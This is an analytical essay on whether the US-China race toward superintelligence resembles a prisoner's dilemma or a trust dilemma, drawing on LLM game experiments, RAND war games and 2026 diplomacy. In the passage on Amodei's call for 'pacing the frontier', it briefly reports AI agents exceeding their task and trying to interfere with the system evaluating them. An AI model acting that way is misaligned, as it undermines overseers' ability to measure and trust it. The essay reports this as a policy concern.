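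When 15 models played against copies of themselves, they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of the stag hunts. The difference is small, given that racing is the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma and mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the stag hunt. The averages also combine opposite patterns.

| Model | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint outcome in stag hunts |
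|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as game theory would predict. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did better in the prisoner's dilemmas than in the stag hunts. This may be because a story about a prisoner's dilemma makes racing look selfish, while a story about a stag hunt draws attention to the risk of misplaced trust.

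When the researchers removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, the models raced much more often, about 91 per cent of the time on average. Adding the payoffs to the stories had a smaller effect, reducing the share of best joint outcomes by about 11 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemmas and games of Chicken. A government could therefore get different advice from an AI system depending on whether it described the situation in words or supplied a table of payoffs. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may be more consistent.

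Cobben and colleagues also tested ways of encouraging cooperation on six models, across all their types of game. Telling the models that a trusted mediator had given both sides recommendations raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. Describing a binding contract raised it by only 3 percentage points, partly because contracts increased the share of Chicken games ending in a crash from 6 to 38 per cent. Once told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight on. This matters for diplomacy because assurance that a rival will hold back encourages restraint in a trust dilemma but racing in Chicken. The mediator's success is harder to apply to states, because the researchers created the mediator by adding a few sentences to the instructions, while the United States and China would first have to agree on someone they both trusted.

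### War games

War games can involve people who know how governments work. Players in RAND's Day After AGI, a series of two-hour exercises, include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND has held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across players, according to Rich Girven, a member of the research team. That works out at about 13 players a session.

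One scenario, Two Moonshots, bears directly on the race. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

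This is some evidence against Katzke and Futerman's prediction that governments that believe in a decisive advantage will prefer that nobody build ASI. The players who believed most strongly in a first-mover advantage seem to have concluded that their country had to act faster. But an aggressive response could include measures other than racing, and a first-mover advantage can fall far short of military dominance. The players may also have recommended speed because they assumed China would not stop, which would be consistent with a trust dilemma.

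RAND's format makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. In another report, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend what the government should do. The scenario was a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can show what one government's advisers might recommend, but not how two governments would react to each other.

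In Intelligence Rising, another tabletop exercise, players take the parts of both the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years described AI races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These are their impressions, not measured rates of conflict and cooperation. The people who design or run such a game decide how dangerous hasty development is, so the conclusion that cooperation is crucial may partly reflect their own beliefs.

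Another problem is the small number of sessions. Smith and colleagues ran their scenario four times. If committees were equally likely to recommend either of two policies, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four agreed. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong and that no voters will punish them. That could make them more willing than real officials to take risks or to trust a rival. Girven says RAND's exercises are meant for preparation, not prediction.

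A war game could still help distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. Organisers could run the same scenario many times and, in half the sessions, tell the American players that reliable inspectors had confirmed a complete halt in China. If the players continued to race, they would show that they preferred racing alone to mutual restraint. If they stopped, distrust would probably explain why they raced in the other sessions. Sessions with Chinese players would be just as important, because an agreement depends on what both governments prefer.

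## What governments, companies and publics have said and done

Researchers cannot test how the US government would act if it believed China had halted, so they have to infer what governments want from their words and actions. Racing is the most visible action but one of the least informative, because it is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Suppose an observer considers the two equally likely, and thinks a state would be certain to race in a prisoner's dilemma and, because trust is so low, 90 per cent likely to race in a trust dilemma. Seeing the state race should then raise the observer's estimate that it is in a prisoner's dilemma only from 50 to 53 per cent.

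### Behaviour that would tell the games apart

| Behaviour | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races against a rival it distrusts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to stop under an agreement that binds both sides | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holds back once it is sure the rival has, even if nobody would punish it for racing | No | No | Yes |
| Pays to find out whether the rival is holding back | No | Only if it can use the answer to retaliate | Yes |

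If a state sincerely offers to stop racing as long as its rival does too, the race is not a deadlock. It could still be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because in both games each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. A state's response to a rival's restraint would show which game it is in, but neither the United States nor China has held back yet, so neither has had to respond.

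Spending on verification is the next best evidence of whether a state prefers mutual restraint. In the RAND trust dilemma with c = 3, a country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to show restraint will race, with an expected payoff of 4.2. If it could first learn what its rival was doing and match it, its expected payoff would be 4.8, so the information is worth up to 0.6. With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the country would race whatever it learned, so in a single round the information is worth nothing.

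Promises are much weaker evidence, because a state that intends to race has reason to make them too. Even a gesture that requires a large sacrifice may prove little. With the payoffs first used for the two games, persuading a racing rival to stop raises a state's payoff from 1 to 10 in the trust dilemma and to 12 in the prisoner's dilemma, so a state that means to cheat would sacrifice more to look trustworthy. A gesture is convincing only if it hurts a cheat more than it hurts an honest state, as opening data centres to inspectors would.

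Each item in the record may be evidence about a state's preferences (how it ranks the possible outcomes), its beliefs about its rival, or neither.

### How dangerous experts, the public and officials think AI is

A government that sees more danger in racing puts a lower value on T. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the institute's polling found that 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

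The polling comes from the organisation that published the Statement, and two of Roussel's co-authors are affiliated with it. Their paper cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as corroboration, but that poll dates from May 2023 and found something broader, that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. The 64 per cent figure is reasonable evidence that many Americans see a serious danger, but it doesn't show what they would want if China carried on, or whether they would give up a chance to race alone.

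James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to ASI and more than $53 billion of investment. His argument concerns S, the payoff for holding back alone. The Statement names no country, so its supporters can answer that they want China to stop too. The objection would then rest on the belief that China won't, which is separate from whether Americans would prefer mutual restraint.

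AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ enough that some imply a prisoner's dilemma and others a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues cite survey data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. In the LessWrong model, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 per cent.

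Roussel and colleagues also argue that officials increasingly share the concern. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to give the government their safety test results. The next month, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute that month, and the United States followed. But the latest government action they cite is from May 2024, and American policy has changed direction since.

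*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach (2025), describes how the Trump administration rolled back AI governance at home and attacked other countries' efforts to coordinate it. The administration kept some work on cybersecurity and alignment, where it recognised that catastrophic harm might occur. Trump himself has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). An administration can hold both positions, but if the president's view decides policy, the perceived danger in Washington is low, which would make a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock more likely.

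### Companies that ask to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies all went on building more powerful models. This could be hypocrisy, but a developer in a trust dilemma would also keep building if nobody else stopped.

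The calls became more specific in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked for OpenAI, quit Anthropic and warned of the dangers of racing to build AI that can improve itself. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman recounts that Amodei pointed to the growing use of AI in AI research and to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Amodei proposed action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Leaders of OpenAI and other companies also made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

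A leading company has a commercial motive for pacing. If it has 40 per cent of the market and expects to fall to 30 per cent if the race continues, it would gain from a general slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. Rules that were expensive to follow might also keep out new competitors. Wagman, who had met senior developers at a private gathering some months earlier, believed their concern about AI's dangers was genuine but thought it fair to ask whether it also served their interests. She finds that suspicion much harder to sustain after the events of September.

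Coxon's resignation is better evidence than a chief executive's appeal, because resigning doesn't gain anyone market share. It shows how dangerous one insider thinks the work is, but not whether rivals would stop. Amodei's appeal suggests that he prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but he would prefer that in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. Anthropic's decision to let METR examine its research is better evidence of the company's preferences, because it accepted some of the burdens of verification before its Chinese rivals had agreed to do the same. But the company may also hope to impress customers and regulators, and it controlled what METR could publish.

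Washington would find it easier to impose limits if its leading developers were asking for them, and this affects what it can credibly offer, though none of this establishes what the United States would do. Chinese officials may draw a different conclusion if they think the companies want to stop the race while those companies are winning.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Shortly before the Washington summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, but he kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

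At the summit the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). American officials call the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement, carried in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), refers only to "artificial intelligence".

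An alert channel does not affect either state's choice between restraint and racing. Even two governments in a deadlock would want to know whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from a system that had escaped control. The channel could stop a state from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack, but it would not show whether the rival was building ASI. Public statements before the November meeting did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

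Using the channel to report a failure would be more informative than creating it. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that reporting a failure makes everyone safer, but the disadvantages fall on whoever reports it, who may also reveal a weakness to attackers. A government that promptly reported an embarrassing failure would therefore give something up for a shared benefit.

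Zhang and Du also call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. As evidence, they say Washington fears China will catch up if the United States slows, and Beijing fears falling further behind if China does. Those fears show that neither wants to hold back alone (P exceeds S), which is also true in a trust dilemma. To show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, they would need evidence that each country would race even if the other had stopped. They propose that the two countries cooperate to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents, which could work in either game because it requires neither country to slow down.

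Bessent described a more substantial result after the November meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said this had nothing to do with competition. The commitment is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only the launch of nuclear weapons. But it limits how states use AI, not what they build, and neither side can check that the other is complying. It therefore has no bearing on preferences about a race to ASI or beliefs about who is holding back.

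The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention an agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two accounts may emphasise different parts of an hour-long conversation, but it would be hard to hold one side to an understanding that only the other has announced.

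Another item from the talks, an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, has more potential. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to make such an exchange, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese testers found the same dangerous behaviour with the same tests, each government would learn something about how the other judged the danger. In the RAND model, two governments that both see enough danger to prefer restraint may still race because neither knows that the other agrees.

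### What China's statements show

Xi's remarks on human control are at least consistent with a preference for mutual restraint, and Chinese policy gives them some support. Werbach notes that China has been more willing than the United States to pass laws on AI. China also assesses chatbots before licensing them, and in 2025 it set up a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. But rules for chatbots are weak evidence of what the government would do if it could build ASI first. "Human control" could also mean control by the Communist Party, which would want obedient AI whether or not it wanted less powerful AI.

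Sceptics also suggest that China calls for coordination because a country that is behind benefits if rules slow the leader, just as a leading company benefits from a freeze. If so, these calls show that China prefers mutual restraint to a race it expects to lose, but not that it would hold back if it drew level. China may also give up little by holding back for now. Werbach thinks AGI matters less to leading Chinese developers and that Chinese policy treats AI as a means to economic growth. Alibaba's investment in ASI is evidence against his view, at least for one large company.

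Both states would gain from restraint in fewer areas than their speeches suggest. Werbach thinks both have a stake in preventing advanced AI from acting in ways its creators didn't intend. Neither is likely to give up AI that can find unknown software flaws or persuade people to become spies, because its own military and intelligence services want those abilities. So the two governments could be in a trust dilemma over systems that might escape control and a prisoner's dilemma over cyber weapons, although much the same research leads to both.

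Offers of talks can also be misread. In July 2026, after news of the planned AI dialogue, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. If Beijing shares this view, it may still believe that Washington prefers a joint halt to a race the United States could lose. But Beijing would have little reason to expect American restraint once the United States felt confident again.

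### Chip controls, distillation and talk of winning

The commentators were right about the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, with a rule that took effect on the day of the meeting. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

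The rule is weak evidence of American preferences, because a government seeking dominance would want to slow its rival, and so would one that wanted mutual restraint but expected China to race. An offer to relax the rule in return for limits on Chinese development would have been stronger evidence. The September talks on alerts did not test such an offer because Bessent had kept chips out of them.

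The rule probably has more effect on beliefs. It confirms Chinese expectations that warmer relations will not bring fewer restrictions, and it gives Beijing another reason to rely on its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to license because it was trying to build up its own industry. Turning down chips it could use now is evidence that China doesn't trust the United States to keep supplying them, but it doesn't show whether China would stop racing if the United States did.

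Supporters of export controls can coherently argue that a longer lead would give the United States room to slow down safely, and Aschenbrenner has made a version of this argument. It would describe actual policy only if the government showed some intention of using the lead for safety. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

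Trump's explanation is the closest the record comes to a statement of preferences, but it leaves unclear whether he would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The United States could keep its lead under guardrails that bound both countries equally, so he may have been thinking of limits on American companies alone, or he may have assumed that China would cheat. In either case he could still prefer mutual restraint. If he wanted the lead to grow, or saw too little danger to make any limits worthwhile, he would prefer to race even if China stopped.

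On 8 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial scale" distillation, which means training their models on American models' outputs, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The companies were not breaking an agreement between the two states, so their conduct is poor evidence of how China would treat one. It may still lower American confidence in Chinese promises. It also gives Washington a reason to doubt that racing ahead would leave China far behind.

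Werbach contrasts three official descriptions of the race. The Biden administration treated AI as a contest that the United States could lead but not necessarily win. Xi has urged China to "take the lead and win advantages", which likewise implies no finish line. The Trump administration says the United States can and should win. Taken literally, that means T exceeds R. But winning can mean several things. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has described the aim as having as much of the world's AI as possible run on American models and hardware. A country could pursue that aim by selling today's AI while agreeing not to build ASI.

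Bessent also gives a defensive reason for staying ahead. He calls the American lead the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. A government that wants a lead because it fears what others will do with AI may well be in a trust dilemma. But it might also want to keep the lead whatever China promised, in which case it would reject any agreement that let China catch up.

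### Declarations without the two rivals

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

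The Paris Call is not evidence of preferences or beliefs about a race between the superpowers. A company can sign it and continue at full speed, and a state that wanted mutual restraint might decline to sign because the text would not restrain its rival. The American absence is more informative alongside Trump's remarks in Shenzhen ten days later. He opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He evidently was not waiting for a stronger global text, though he might still accept a bilateral deal.

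On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is not evidence of what Washington or Beijing wants, but their responses on oversight could be, because a government that intended to cheat would want to keep inspectors out of its laboratories.

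### When a state is not one player

All these readings assume that a government has a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their model but acknowledge that "nested games" go on inside each country. In the United States, a party that wants to keep the presidency may favour policies that pay off within a four-year term even if they are worse for the country later. A ban on ASI has this problem because voters would notice any lost growth but not a catastrophe that the ban prevented.

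The November meeting came just after the Republicans had lost heavily in the midterm elections. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a deal on farm exports could help Trump in agricultural states. Chen also thought that starting with an easy subject could build trust for harder ones such as AI. But a president who needs good news from a summit has a reason to announce cooperation on AI whether or not he wants restraint. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the changing politics in Washington could put the truce at risk.

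Different departments may also be pursuing different policies. The Treasury led the AI talks with China while the Commerce Department was tightening the chip rules. Bessent had spoken of differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but after the Shenzhen meeting he played them down and said that everyone was following the president's instructions. An observer in Beijing could see either a deliberate combination of pressure and reassurance or a disagreement between departments. If the departments disagree, neither the talks nor the rules show what the United States as a whole prefers.

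A divided government may not have a consistent order of preferences. Suppose three groups have equal influence over American policy and rank three of the possible outcomes as follows.

| Group | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security officials | The US races alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing |
| Technology exporters | Mutual racing | The US races alone | Mutual restraint |
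| Critics of concentrated power | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | The US races alone |

The exporters sell most when both countries are building, and the critics fear an American monopoly on ASI more than a rivalry. The officials and exporters form a majority that prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. The officials and critics form another that prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and the exporters and critics form one that prefers mutual racing to racing alone. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no set of payoffs can represent them. This government would refuse to stop even if China did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would also vote for mutual racing over racing alone. Its policy could depend on which two outcomes its officials happened to compare.

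Companies complicate matters because they share in the profits of a race but bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. They can also choose warnings that suit their position, saying that China will win if they want less regulation, or that AI is moving too fast if they are ahead. Either warning may be true, but a government that relies on companies for information about both China and the danger will find it hard to tell fact from self-interest. The Chinese government has a similar problem if Alibaba is pursuing artificial superintelligence while China's leaders call for human control.

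Divisions also make promises less durable. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That may reassure Xi about Trump, but an agreement to hold back would have to outlast Trump, who cannot bind his successor. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027.
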